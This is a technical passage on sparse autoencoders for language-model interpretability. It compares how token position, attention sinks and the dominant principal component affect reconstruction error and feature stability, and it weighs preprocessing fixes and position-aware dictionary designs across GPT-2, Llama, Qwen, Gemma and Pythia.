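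These averages over all tokens barely reflect early positions, which are a small part of the data. Suppose the budget is 32 features per token, but the first ten tokens need only 12 each. BatchTopK can then move 200 features to the remaining tokens. That gives each of them 1.7 extra features in a text of 128 tokens, but only 0.2 in a text of 1,024. If the number of features needed levels off after the first few tokens, a fixed count mainly harms those tokens, by giving them features they don't need.

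The best budget may depend more on content than on position. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had a language model rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from a text's last activation. Their SAE sets $K$ according to the predicted complexity. In their examples for Pythia-160M, $K$ ranges from 103 to 394, and they report better reconstruction than with fixed-sparsity methods across ten language models. The range depends partly on the chosen minimum and maximum, so it doesn't directly measure what each text needs. The probe was also trained only on activations from the ends of 1,024-token contexts, so its predictions are less reliable at early positions.

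Varying the number of active features per token still assumes that codes at different positions are independent, so a topic that lasts for many tokens takes up budget at each one. *Priors in Time* proposes predicting part of each vector from earlier tokens, but *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method loses much of its reconstruction quality when the decoder can use only a few activations per token, because the predicted part of the code is dense.

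### Too little budget or the wrong atoms

A vector can need many features because it contains many concepts, or because the dictionary lacks a suitable atom. Suppose the model represents a single concept as $(1, 0)$, but the dictionary has only the atoms $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. The SAE can still reconstruct the vector exactly, but it takes two features:

$$0.8\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (1,\ 0)$$

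Adding the atom $(1, 0)$ would remove the error at $K = 1$ without a larger budget, even though the budget looks too small. Letting the number of active features vary would also remove the error, but the code would still describe one concept with two features.

Conversely, one atom sometimes stands for several concepts. In a model whose input always starts with BOS, the vector at position 1 depends only on the token there, so it can take at most one value per vocabulary token. *Tokenized SAEs* describes how the most common tokens get their own features, while rarer ones share a feature with similar tokens. If "Paris" has its own atom, that atom might reconstruct nearly the whole vector at position 1, even if the model represents a city, a capital and a link to France there. The low error at early positions may therefore reflect well-matched atoms rather than a lack of concepts. Later in a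 text, context changes the vector for "Paris", so the same atom reconstructs less of it.

We could separate the two explanations by training a second dictionary on vectors from a narrow range of positions and comparing it with the shared one at the same budget. If the second dictionary has a much lower error, the shared atoms are the problem. If both need many features, the vectors probably contain more. The second dictionary would need enough data and similar training for a fair test, and its features might still combine several concepts.

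For positions well into a text, extra content seems the more likely explanation, because most training vectors come from those positions and the atoms should suit them. The first position in GPT-2, by contrast, is rare in Gao and colleagues' training data, and scaling all inputs to the same length reduced its weight further. Its poor predictions could come from missing atoms for the small part of the vector that the next-token prediction depends on. If so, a larger budget would be an inefficient way to fix them.

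## Leaving tokens out, rescaling them or removing a direction

Researchers can correct for a few unusual tokens while keeping a single dictionary with the same parameters at every position. They can leave these tokens out of training, or transform every activation before the encoder and reverse the transformation after the decoder. The table lists five such corrections.

| Correction | Before encoding | After decoding | Usable on |
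|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out special tokens or first positions | No change | No change | All tokens except those left out |
| Drop tokens of extreme length | No change | No change | Tokens below the cutoff |
| Normalise each token | Divide the vector by its length | Multiply by the same length | All tokens |
| Whiten | Rescale every principal component | Undo the rescaling | All tokens |
| Remove PC1 | Subtract the part along PC1 | Add the same part back | All tokens |

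None of these five methods makes the dictionary position-aware. Leaving out position 0 uses the position only to choose the training data, and the finished SAE has no parameter that depends on $t$. The other four depend only on the activation vector, so they treat identical vectors at positions 5 and 500 the same way. This helps in models where delimiters become sinks, because the correction applies wherever a sink occurs. But none of the five specifically targets the gradual change of the average activation along GPT-2's context.

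### Leaving out special tokens

Several public releases leave out special tokens. Gemma Scope leaves out beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. Delisle and Tan report the same for Llama Scope, a suite of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and for the Gemma 3 SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues also leave out the fixed text that opens the user's turn, because its vectors are much longer than others and its tokens are the same in every document.

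Anyone who inserts such an SAE into the language model should keep the original activations at the excluded tokens, since the SAE was not trained to reconstruct them.

The ratio of content FVU to FVU shows how well this works, because it depends almost entirely on PC1's share of the variance. For the Llama Scope SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested, the ratio is at most 1.06, so PC1 holds at most about 5% of the variance. With BOS included, PC1 held 97% in Llama's middle layer. The ratio is still 1.56 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and reaches 2.2 in Gemma 3 1B, which implies shares of about 36% and 55%, so ordinary tokens in these two models must also vary strongly along PC1.

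GPT-2 has no BOS token in these experiments, so a filter for special tokens would miss its sink, and researchers have to exclude position 0 instead. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs with ten seeds, using only the tokens after the first. The share of the 50 most important features with a match in another SAE rose from 5.5% to 40%. Removing PC1 instead raised it to 65%. The importance ranking still included first tokens, which these SAEs had not trained on, so the comparison may understate the benefit of leaving them out of training.

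Users of SAELens, Decode Research's library for training SAEs, can set the length of the training contexts with `context_size`, which also changes the share of training tokens that are first in their context.

### Dropping tokens of extreme length

A filter based on activation norm can catch sinks that are not special tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The Qwen team dropped activations with extremely large norms to stabilise training. These occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

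The team doesn't give the cutoff, so users can't know exactly which tokens the SAEs are meant for. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on six of the SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same tokens, about 0.8% of the total, so the extreme vectors are clearly separate from the rest. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs again removed about 0.8%, but a cutoff of 20 removed nothing, so one multiple of the median may not suit every layer.

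The table shows how much these tokens affect the scores of SAEs that use 50 features per token. The filter's threshold here is 10 times the median.

| Layer | FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | FVU, filtered | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 178 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| 18 | 0.225 | 20.8 | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| 30 | 0.074 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.308 |

A content FVU of 178 is a complete failure. At layer 18, the FVU is misleadingly lower over all tokens than over the filtered ones, even though the error outside PC1 is about 21 times the variance there.

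The SAEs probably fail on extreme tokens because the encoder's outputs grow with the length of its input. Suppose a unit-length encoder direction with a small bias has a cosine of only 0.1 with a sink vector of length 3,000. Its activation is then about 300, which may exceed the length of an ordinary vector. TopK then adds dozens of such irrelevant atoms to the reconstruction. Allowing more features per token can make this worse. At layer 7, the SAE with 100 features per token has a lower error on ordinary tokens than the one with 50, but its FVU on all tokens is 1.10.

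### Normalising each token

Normalising divides each activation by its own length before encoding and multiplies the reconstruction by that length afterwards. Errors of the same relative size then count equally in training. Without normalisation, an error of 10% of the vector's length adds 100 to the squared error for a vector of length 100, but 90,000 for a sink of length 3,000. With normalisation, both errors add 0.01.

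It also removes the effect of vector length on which activations exceed a shared threshold. Dividing all activations by one fixed number does neither. Lieberum and colleagues divide each layer's activations by a fixed number so that the same training settings work across layers, but sinks remain just as long relative to other tokens. After training, they build the scaling factor into the SAE's weights so that users don't have to scale anything.

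For their GPT-2 SAEs, Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each token vector's coordinates and then normalised the vector. Delisle and Tan measured one of these SAEs and found that the ratio of content FVU to FVU is 1.03 for the normalised vectors but 10.9 for the original ones. The SAE trains on data without a dominant direction, but FVU measured in the original units still mostly reflects PC1.

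### Whitening

Normalisation changes the balance between tokens, whereas whitening changes the balance between directions. Delisle and Tan first rotate the activations so that each coordinate is one principal component. They then rescale coordinate $i$:

$$y_i = \frac{v_i^\top (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}\lambda_1$$

Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th principal component, $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it, and $\mu$ is the mean activation. The SAE encodes and reconstructs $y$, and the inverse transformation then restores the original scale.

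Without $\epsilon$, whitening would give every direction a variance of 1, including directions that contain almost only noise. With $\epsilon$, whitening still stops PC1 from dominating but keeps very weak components weak. For example, if $\lambda_1 = 10{,}000$, then $\epsilon = 1$, and the variance along PC1 becomes almost exactly 1. An original variance of 1 becomes 0.5, and an original variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.01.

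Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), cited by Delisle and Tan, found that whitening improves sparse probing, a test of how well a few features can classify texts, but makes reconstruction less accurate.

### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan propose a more targeted correction, which they call bypass. It has four steps:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the unit vector $v_1$ along PC1 from the training activations.
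2. For each activation $x$, compute its value along PC1, $c = v_1^\top(x - \mu)$.
3. Give the SAE only the remainder, $x - \mu - c\,v_1$.
4. Add $\mu$ and $c\,v_1$ to the SAE's output.

For example, if PC1 is the first coordinate and $x - \mu = (100, 3, 4)$, the SAE receives $(0, 3, 4)$. If it outputs $(0, 3, 3.5)$, the result after step 4 is $\mu + (100, 3, 3.5)$. The language model still receives the large value that its attention sink depends on, but no SAE feature has to represent it.

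The value $c$ comes from the activation itself, so the method works on sinks at any position. Because $c$ is one more number per token than a standard SAE uses, a fair comparison should give the method one fewer feature per token, for example 63 instead of 64.

### A comparison on the same activations

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with each kind of preprocessing on the same activations and reversed the preprocessing before measuring the errors. The table gives averages over three seeds. "Ordinary tokens" are those with norms below ten times the median. The loss is the language model's prediction loss with the SAE's reconstructions inserted at all tokens.

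| Model and method | FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU, ordinary tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2** | | | | |
| Standard | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 4.11 |
| Extreme tokens dropped in training | 3.53 | 76.9 | 0.134 | 5.32 |
| Each token normalised | 0.0044 | 0.138 | – | 4.13 |
| Whitened | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 4.14 |
| PC1 removed, 63 features | 0.0043 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 4.12 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | | | |
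| Standard | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 0.278 | 2.50 |
| Extreme tokens dropped in training | 0.315 | 253 | 0.343 | 2.87 |
| Each token normalised | 0.00059 | 0.474 | – | 2.66 |
| Whitened | 0.00096 | 0.196 | 0.228 | 2.46 |
| PC1 removed, 63 features | 0.00025 | 0.202 | 0.236 | 2.47 |

In GPT-2, dropping the extreme tokens very slightly improves reconstruction of ordinary tokens but fails badly when the SAE also has to handle the sinks. The other methods barely differ from the standard SAE. The GPT-2 results give little reason to choose any of these methods for more accurate reconstruction.

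The differences in Qwen are much larger. Removing PC1 lowers the content error by 38% at the same total budget, and whitening lowers it by 39%. Whitening also raises the overall FVU to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, but does not visibly harm the model's predictions. Normalising each token increases the error, and dropping extreme tokens makes reconstruction worse even on ordinary tokens.

Whitening and PC1 removal probably give similar results in Qwen because they do nearly the same thing there. The variance outside PC1 totals about 0.11% of $\lambda_1$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01% of $\lambda_1$, so at most 11 other components can have a variance above $\epsilon$. Whitening divides nearly all the others by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so they keep roughly their original proportions while PC1 shrinks by a factor of about 100 relative to them.

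The poor results for the other two methods may come from the mean. Suppose a share $p$ of the tokens has the value $A$ along PC1 and all others have 0. The mean is then $pA$, so subtracting it leaves every ordinary token at $-pA$. The square of this offset, relative to the variance along PC1, is

$$\frac{p^2A^2}{p(1-p)A^2} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In Qwen, about 1.9% of tokens are extreme, and the variance along PC1 is about 890 times the variance elsewhere, so the squared offset of an ordinary token is about 17 times the content variance. In GPT-2, the squared offset is less than half the content variance.

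The SAE's bias could cancel a constant offset, but it starts at zero, and at the learning rate in these experiments each coordinate can move by only about 6 during training. That is probably too little for an offset concentrated in a few coordinates, so features have to cancel the rest. This would explain why Qwen's standard SAEs use so many features that point partly along PC1, even on ordinary tokens.

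Normalisation doesn't help because the offset still makes up most of each vector. Dropping extreme tokens doesn't help either if the mean still includes them, although this doesn't explain why the error rises. Removing PC1 takes out the offset as well as the sinks. If this explanation is right, computing the mean from ordinary tokens alone might make filtering work better in Qwen, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

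### How removing PC1 changes the features

Removing PC1 affects feature stability more than reconstruction. In the models whose top 50 features were less stable than the rest, the share of those features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma models already had stable top features, and their share rose by at most 6.5 percentage points. Across the whole dictionary, the share of matched features changed little in most models.

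Removing PC1 alone accounts for nearly all of this gain. In Pythia-160M, it raised the share of matched top features from 4% to 86%. Removing the first two components gave 90%, and removing between five and fifty gave 74 to 84%. The choice of direction matters. In crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 from both inputs raised the share from 2.0–3.7% to 83–93%, while removing a random direction from each left it at or below 3.3%.

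Content error on held-out text fell by 0.8 to 33.9%, but only Qwen's fell by more than 5%. Two thirds of Qwen's reduction came from the 1.9% of its tokens that are extreme. The error on its ordinary tokens fell by 15%.

Removing PC1 also affects the language model's predictions most in Qwen. Inserting a standard SAE raised Qwen's loss by 0.115, and removing PC1 reduced this increase by 44%. The reduction was 8% in GPT-2, but these figures come from a single seed. In the three-seed comparison above, GPT-2's loss was the same with and without PC1 removal when both SAEs used 64 features.

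In sparse probing tests, Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on 20 features at a time. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy across four tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. This is unsurprising, because PC1 contains almost no information about these tasks. Removing it from the full activation changed classifier accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

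The results for interpretability are mixed. On the earlier test with two language models, the scores for the 100 most important features rose in GPT-2, Qwen and three of the Pythia models. In Pythia-1.4B, they rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one assignment of roles and from 0.67 to 0.74 with the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fell from about 0.83 to 0.74, and they also fell in Gemma 2 2B. Llama's scores may have fallen because some of its most important features had been active almost only on the BOS token, a pattern that is easy to describe.

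Removing PC1 can also leave useful information outside the dictionary. In Llama, a linear regression on the full activation explained 55% of the variance in how surprising the next token was, compared with 19% after PC1 was removed. The difference may come largely from the BOS token, where the model has to predict a text's first word without context.

In the vision transformer DINOv2, removing PC1 lowered content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333, and the share of matched features across the dictionary fell from 29% to 17%. The gains in stability may therefore not carry over to vision models. Removing PC1 also helps little where PC1 doesn't dominate. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, the share of matched top features fell from 96% to 92%.

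### Excluding features from the ranking

Researchers who already have an SAE can avoid retraining it by leaving features that point partly along PC1 out of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan exclude every feature whose atom $d_j$ satisfies

$$(d_j^\top v_1)^2 \ge 0.01$$

For a unit-length atom, this means a cosine of at least 0.1 with PC1 in either direction. The rule excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of active features. Of the new top 50, 77.5% to 96% have a match, about as many as after retraining without PC1.

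Removing one of the new top features from GPT-2 raises the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for one of the original top 50. We would expect this smaller effect if the original scores came mostly from broken cancellations. SAEs retrained without PC1 give a similar figure of 0.014.

Delisle and Tan ran a steering experiment to test whether the new ranking finds more useful features. They chose five features from each ranking's top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. To succeed, the edit had to make the model switch between "is" and "are", but leave the verb unchanged when the copied activations came from a sentence in which only another noun had changed.

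| Model | Original top 50 | PC1-aligned features excluded | Retrained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The success rates are low partly because the edit is weak. Doubling the change in activation raised success after exclusion to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen, while success with the original rankings stayed below 1%. In Pythia-160M, however, success remained at 0% with every ranking.

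The fixed threshold is less selective in small models, because random directions are closer to one another in fewer dimensions. Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates, so about 2.4% of random directions would meet the threshold. It excluded 3.9% of the model's features, so more than half of those excluded may be ordinary. Excluding features also leaves the SAE unchanged, so nearly all of its budget on a sink token still goes to reconstructing PC1.

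## Giving the dictionary position-specific parameters

A position-aware dictionary has at least one parameter that depends on the token position $t$. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an SAE for a language model that takes the token position as an input, so the evidence has to come from a language-model experiment that didn't use an SAE, from SAEs for image generators, and from dictionaries that vary with something other than position.

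The table runs from designs that share almost everything to separate dictionaries. The counts are for GPT-2's $d = 768$, with 24,576 features and 128 positions, where the shared encoder and decoder have 37.7 million weights. The counts exclude the few shared parameters that the new ones replace.

| Design | What depends on position | Added parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | A vector $b_t$ | 98,304 | 0.3% |
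| Gain | One number $g_t$ | 128 | under 0.001% |
| Threshold for every feature | $\theta_{j,t}$ | 3.1 million | 8.3% |
| Extra atoms for the first tokens | Access to 256 atoms at positions 0–7 | 393,216 | 1.0% |
| Atoms mixed from four shared banks | Four mixing weights | 113 million | 300% |
| Separate dictionaries | Everything | 4.8 billion | 12,700% |

### A bias for each position

The simplest design subtracts a vector $b_t$ before encoding and adds it back after decoding:

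$$f_t = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x_t - b_t) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}} f_t + b_t$$

The natural choice for $b_t$ is the position's mean $\mu_t$, which needs no training. An average over 1,000 texts estimates $\mu_t$ with an expected squared error of 0.1% of the variance at that position.

The position-specific biases add 98,304 numbers, as many as the encoder and decoder weights of 64 atoms. Joseph Bloom's SAE on GPT-2's input used about 50 atoms for position, so replacing them with biases wouldn't save parameters. It would save part of the sparsity budget, because a bias doesn't count as an active feature. If the position means lie close to a 12-dimensional space, as Song and Zhong's estimate for GPT-2 suggests, writing the biases as $b_t = b + Uc_t$, with 12 columns in $U$, reduces the extra numbers to 10,752.

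Subtracting $\mu_t$ removes everything about position that a linear regression could find. The remainder averages zero at every position, so for any function $g$ of the position

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t - \mu_t)\,g(t)\big] = 0$$

Even in models with RoPE, the activations contain a lot of positional information to remove. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan could explain 95% of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position from the activations without their first principal component. But even after the subtraction, the spread of the activations and the directions in which they vary can still differ between positions.

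At GPT-2's input, a position-specific bias should remove the effect of position completely. The vector there is $e_w + p_t$, so subtracting $p_t$ leaves only the token's embedding, and each token feature would have the same activation at every position. GPT-2's weights include $p_t$ for all 1,024 positions, so the SAE should also work beyond the context length it was trained on. This argument relies on the formula for the input, which doesn't hold in deeper layers.

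### When a constant per position is enough

The nearest direct evidence comes from Delisle and Tan, who replaced each token's PC1 value with a mean. Using the mean for the token's position rather than the overall mean fully restored Llama's loss, but left Qwen's 1.86 above normal, which multiplies its perplexity by more than six.

Across all eight models in the experiment, the position mean undid these shares of the damage that the overall mean had done:

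| Model | Damage undone by the position mean |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% |
| Pythia-160M | 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 26% |

To see what separates the models, write $c$ for the PC1 coefficient and split its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[c \mid t]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(c \mid t)\big]$$

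A constant per position reproduces the first term but not the second. If position 0 has the value 100 in every text, its mean is also 100, so the constant is exact. Suppose instead that one token in 50 is a sink with the value 100, at unpredictable positions, and all other tokens have the value 0. The mean at each position is then 2, which is far too small for the sinks and slightly too large for the other tokens. A constant is enough when the second term is small or the language model doesn't use it.

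This tests the language model, not a trained dictionary. An SAE with a bias still receives $x_t - b_t$, so in Qwen it could reconstruct the later sinks with features and avoid most of that loss. But it would then need features along PC1 again, and these could be as unstable as before. In Llama, the bias would remove most of the need for such features, though nobody has checked whether the top of the importance ranking would become stable.

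The experiment also covers only one direction, PC1, in texts of at most 128 tokens. Removing the second principal component raised GPT-2's loss from 3.929 to 4.219, but the experiment did not include position means for that component. GPT-2's position curve spans about 11 dimensions, so the 99% result for PC1 doesn't establish that a bias would be enough for the others.

### A lookup table for tokens

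*Tokenized SAEs* adds a trained lookup table to the SAE, indexed by the current token instead of its position. The encoder stays the same, and the decoder adds one vector for the token $w_t$:

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}} f_t + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(w_t)$$

The researchers added the table because a token's activation, even in deep layers, resembles the activation of the same token directly after BOS. Ordinary SAEs use many features to reproduce this shared part. The researchers therefore started each entry at half of that context-free activation and let training adjust it.

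On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality. Across GPT-2's layers, they reached the final scores of ordinary TopK SAEs 6 to 10 times faster. The table below gives the increase in prediction loss, relative to the model's normal loss, when reconstructions from SAEs with 50 active features replace the activations in Pythia-1.4B. These SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens.

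| Layer | TopK | TopK with lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The features also seem to change. In a blind comparison, the researchers rated 20 features per SAE from 1 (responds to single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK, though they caution that this is a small sample.

The drawbacks are moderate. According to a longer post on *Tokenized SAEs*, the table triples the size of the GPT-2 SAEs and adds about 5% to the computation. Between 10% and 50% of the features in layers 5 to 10 never became useful, up to twice as many as with ordinary TopK. The post also discusses the objection that a built-in assumption about tokens could improve the scores without improving the features. It replies that constraints can help interpretation, but concedes that nobody can check every case.

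These results show that a bias can help even when the SAE could learn the same thing with features. In RoPE models, a position table would probably help less than a token table, because the token accounts for much of the vector throughout a text, while the measured effect of position is mostly at the start. The position table is also about 390 times smaller.

The two tables overlap at the first token. If BOS comes first in every text and nowhere else, its entry in the token table is a bias for position 0. An SAE with a token table would then handle Llama's sink without position information. At GPT-2's input, a token table and a position table together would reproduce $e_w + p_t$ exactly, with no active features.

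### Gains and thresholds

Activations can also be longer at some positions than at others. To correct for this, we can divide $x_t - b_t$ by a gain $g_t$ before encoding and multiply the decoded features by $g_t$ afterwards. Unlike normalising each token, this uses the typical length at the position, so it preserves differences between tokens at the same position. If the encoder has no bias, dividing the input by $g_t$ makes the same features fire as multiplying all thresholds by $g_t$. A separate threshold for every feature and position is much more flexible. For example, it allows a feature to fire easily at position 2 but rarely at position 100. These thresholds require 3.1 million parameters.

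Researchers have tried this kind of correction on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. Here the step, or timestep, plays the role of the position. *DifFRACT* (2026) trains transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and first changes each input $x$ to

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot \big(1 + \mathrm{scale}(e_t)\big) + \mathrm{shift}(e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is a vector that encodes the timestep and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Without this change, the transcoders for the part of the model that processes text had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. *TIDE* (2025) applies a similar scale and shift in a TopK SAE and reports much faster convergence and better performance, though its SAE without them already reconstructed fairly well.

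For 128 text positions, a table with one scale and one shift per coordinate would need 196,608 numbers, or 0.5% of the shared SAE's weights. The benefit for text is hard to predict from these results. A diffusion model works on nearly pure noise at the start and a nearly finished image at the end, and it rescales its activations according to the timestep. Positions 100 and 101 in a RoPE language model probably differ much less than those two stages do.

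### Extra atoms and mixed atoms

A bias and a gain leave the atoms alone. If the first few tokens need directions that no other token uses, the dictionary can include atoms that are available only there:

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}} f_t + V h_t + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad h_t = 0 \;\text{ for } t \ge 8$$

A $V$ with 256 columns adds as many parameters as 256 extra atoms in the shared dictionary. The shared atoms would be more flexible, so the only advantage of restricting atoms to certain positions is that they cannot fire elsewhere. That may matter, because the first-position feature in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs also fired weakly on many other tokens.

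Another option is to let every atom change gradually along the text. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* does this for filters in image networks. The 2020 paper builds the filters at each location as a weighted sum of $K$ shared filter banks, with separate weights for each location. A single bank gives an ordinary convolution apart from a scale factor, while as many banks as locations allow completely different filters everywhere. In an SAE, atom $j$ at position $t$ would be

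$$d_{j,t} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_t^{(k)}\, d_j^{(k)}$$

For example, if the two versions of an atom are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights at position 5 are 0.8 and 0.6, the atom there is (0.8, 0.6). Four banks need only 512 mixing weights, but each bank is as large as a whole dictionary.

Convolutional sparse coding offers a cheaper version. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Online Convolutional Sparse Coding with Sample-Dependent Dictionary*, give every signal $i$ its own dictionary

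$$D_i = BW_i$$

where $B$ contains a small number $R$ of shared base atoms and $W_i$ mixes them into $K$ atoms for that signal. With $K = 100$ and $R = 10$, this needs a hundredth of the memory of the best earlier online method. It also reconstructed images better than a variant that used the same mixing weights for all of them.

On short video clips, with 50 atoms mixed from 10, the reconstruction quality was 38.0 decibels, compared with 33.2 for the earlier method, so the squared error was roughly a third as large. On two small sets of photographs, the two methods performed about equally well.

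Part of this gain probably comes from fitting $W_i$ to each test signal, which adds $R \times K$ numbers to its description. Position-specific weights would be fixed after training and contain no information about the text. The result therefore supports building atoms from a shared base, but it is little evidence on whether those atoms should depend on position.

The savings don't carry over to SAEs either. With a kernel length of 1, every mixed atom lies in the space spanned by the $R$ base atoms, so ten base atoms could cover only 10 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. An SAE would need about as many base atoms as its activations have dimensions. The convolutional model can use fewer because shifted copies of a few atoms can overlap and combine into many more patterns.

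### Unseen positions and lost comparisons

A table of biases has no entries for positions beyond the training contexts. For a RoPE model, one remedy is to use separate biases for the first 25 positions, where Ruscio and colleagues found most of the effect, and a single bias for all later ones. This takes 26 vectors and works at any length. GPT-2's mean changes along the whole context, but the context ends at 1,024 tokens, so a complete table needs only 786,432 numbers. A complete table for a model with 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 positions would need 410 million.

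The SAE also needs the correct position. If someone leaves out BOS, the SAE adds the mean sink vector to an ordinary token, which can produce an error many times as long as the true activation. Training code would also have to keep each vector's position label when it shuffles the data, as *Tokenized SAEs* requires for tokens.

Subtracting the mean can remove content as well. Suppose 30% of texts start with a title, and a title feature is 1 at that position in those texts and 0 in the others. The feature's mean there is 0.3, so after subtraction its value is 0.7 in texts with a title and −0.3 in the rest. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE has to leave the −0.3 out of its reconstruction or use a second atom that points the other way.

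Features become harder to compare across positions as the parameters depend more on position. A position-specific bias leaves every feature's directions the same at all positions. A position-specific gain does too, but an activation of 3 represents different amounts at different positions, so activations must be multiplied by $g_t$ before they are compared. With mixed atoms, a feature's direction changes with position. With separate dictionaries, features would have to be matched across positions before they could be compared.

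*SharedSAE* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the blocks of a diffusion model. Separate dictionaries fit each block's activations but lose the identity of features across blocks. Its method instead trains one dictionary for several blocks and all timesteps.

### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would be to train several SAEs on the same activations: one fully shared, one with a bias only at position 0, one with a bias at every position, and one with a second dictionary for the first eight positions. GPT-2, Llama with BOS, and Qwen would suit this test because their sinks and position means behave so differently.

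All versions should have the same number of parameters. The shared SAE would get 64 extra atoms to match the full table of biases, and the second dictionary's atoms would come out of the common total. The average number of active features should also be equal, both overall and at the early positions, because a design could otherwise look better just by shifting active features to those positions.

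The researchers would then measure each position's error relative to the variance at that position, along with the effect on the model's predictions. Both are necessary because predictions can be poor even when the normalised error is low, as at GPT-2's first token. An error at one position can also harm predictions at later ones, so the test should insert the reconstruction at one position at a time and record the loss there and at later tokens. The effect on predictions was noisy in the curves of Lieberum and colleagues. For the loss at early positions, collecting more data would take little compute, since measuring position 5 requires only the first few tokens of each text.

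To check whether features keep their identity across positions, the researchers could start the same sentence at position 5 and at position 90 and count how many active features the two copies share. Earlier text also changes which features are active, so they would need a baseline, such as the overlap between two copies at position 90 that follow different texts. For mixed atoms, they could measure the cosine similarity between each atom's versions at the two positions.

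Finally, every SAE should be trained on 128-token contexts and tested on 1,024-token ones, with the bias from the last trained position reused for all later positions. Training a second set on 1,024-token contexts would show how much of any failure comes from positions missing from training.

The position-mean experiment suggests that a bias at position 0 should provide most of the benefit in Llama, and that the full table should add something in GPT-2, whose mean keeps changing. In Qwen, neither should help much with sinks at later tokens. If the second dictionary clearly beats the full table of biases at early positions, those tokens need different atoms and not just a different mean.

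## Dictionaries that span several tokens

An SAE encodes each token's vector separately, even with a different bias or gain for every position. Convolutional sparse coding (CSC) with a kernel length $L$ above 1 would let one activation help reconstruct several neighbouring vectors, with the same weights at every position. Each atom is then a block $D_j$ with $d$ rows and $L$ columns, as in the multichannel model.

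### One activation for three tokens

Suppose the vectors at "New", "York" and "City" are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) whenever this phrase occurs. An SAE with $L = 1$ has to activate a feature at each token, which makes three activations. With $L = 3$, the whole phrase can be one atom that is active once:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix} = D_j \cdot 1$$

For GPT-2 with 24,576 atoms, the decoder would grow from 18.9 million to 56.6 million weights. If the encoder also reads three vectors at a time, the encoder and decoder together would have 113.2 million weights, 75.5 million more than an ordinary SAE has.

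A design with fewer weights gives each atom a single direction, whose strength varies over the three tokens. It would add only 73,728 weights to the decoder. Dupré La Tour and colleagues use this restriction in their atoms for brain recordings. An atom with a single direction suits a topic that lasts for several tokens, but it can't represent the phrase above, because the three vectors point in different directions.

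### Gaps, overlaps and later tokens

Phrases vary in length and often have gaps. "Picked up the book" can become "picked the book up" or "picked the old book up". Because an atom's columns are fixed, the dictionary needs a separate atom for each gap length. With $L = 8$, a pattern of two words that are one to seven tokens apart takes seven atoms.

Overlapping copies also make the codes ambiguous. Suppose a topic adds the same vector $u$ to every token in a long passage, and an atom has $u$ in each of its three columns. Copies that start at tokens 0, 3, 6 and so on reproduce the topic exactly. Copies that start at tokens 1, 4, 7 do equally well except near the ends of the passage, so where the passage starts and ends can determine the code in the middle. An encoder that computes each activation in a single pass can only approximate the best code, because the best activation for each copy depends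 on the activations of the copies it overlaps.

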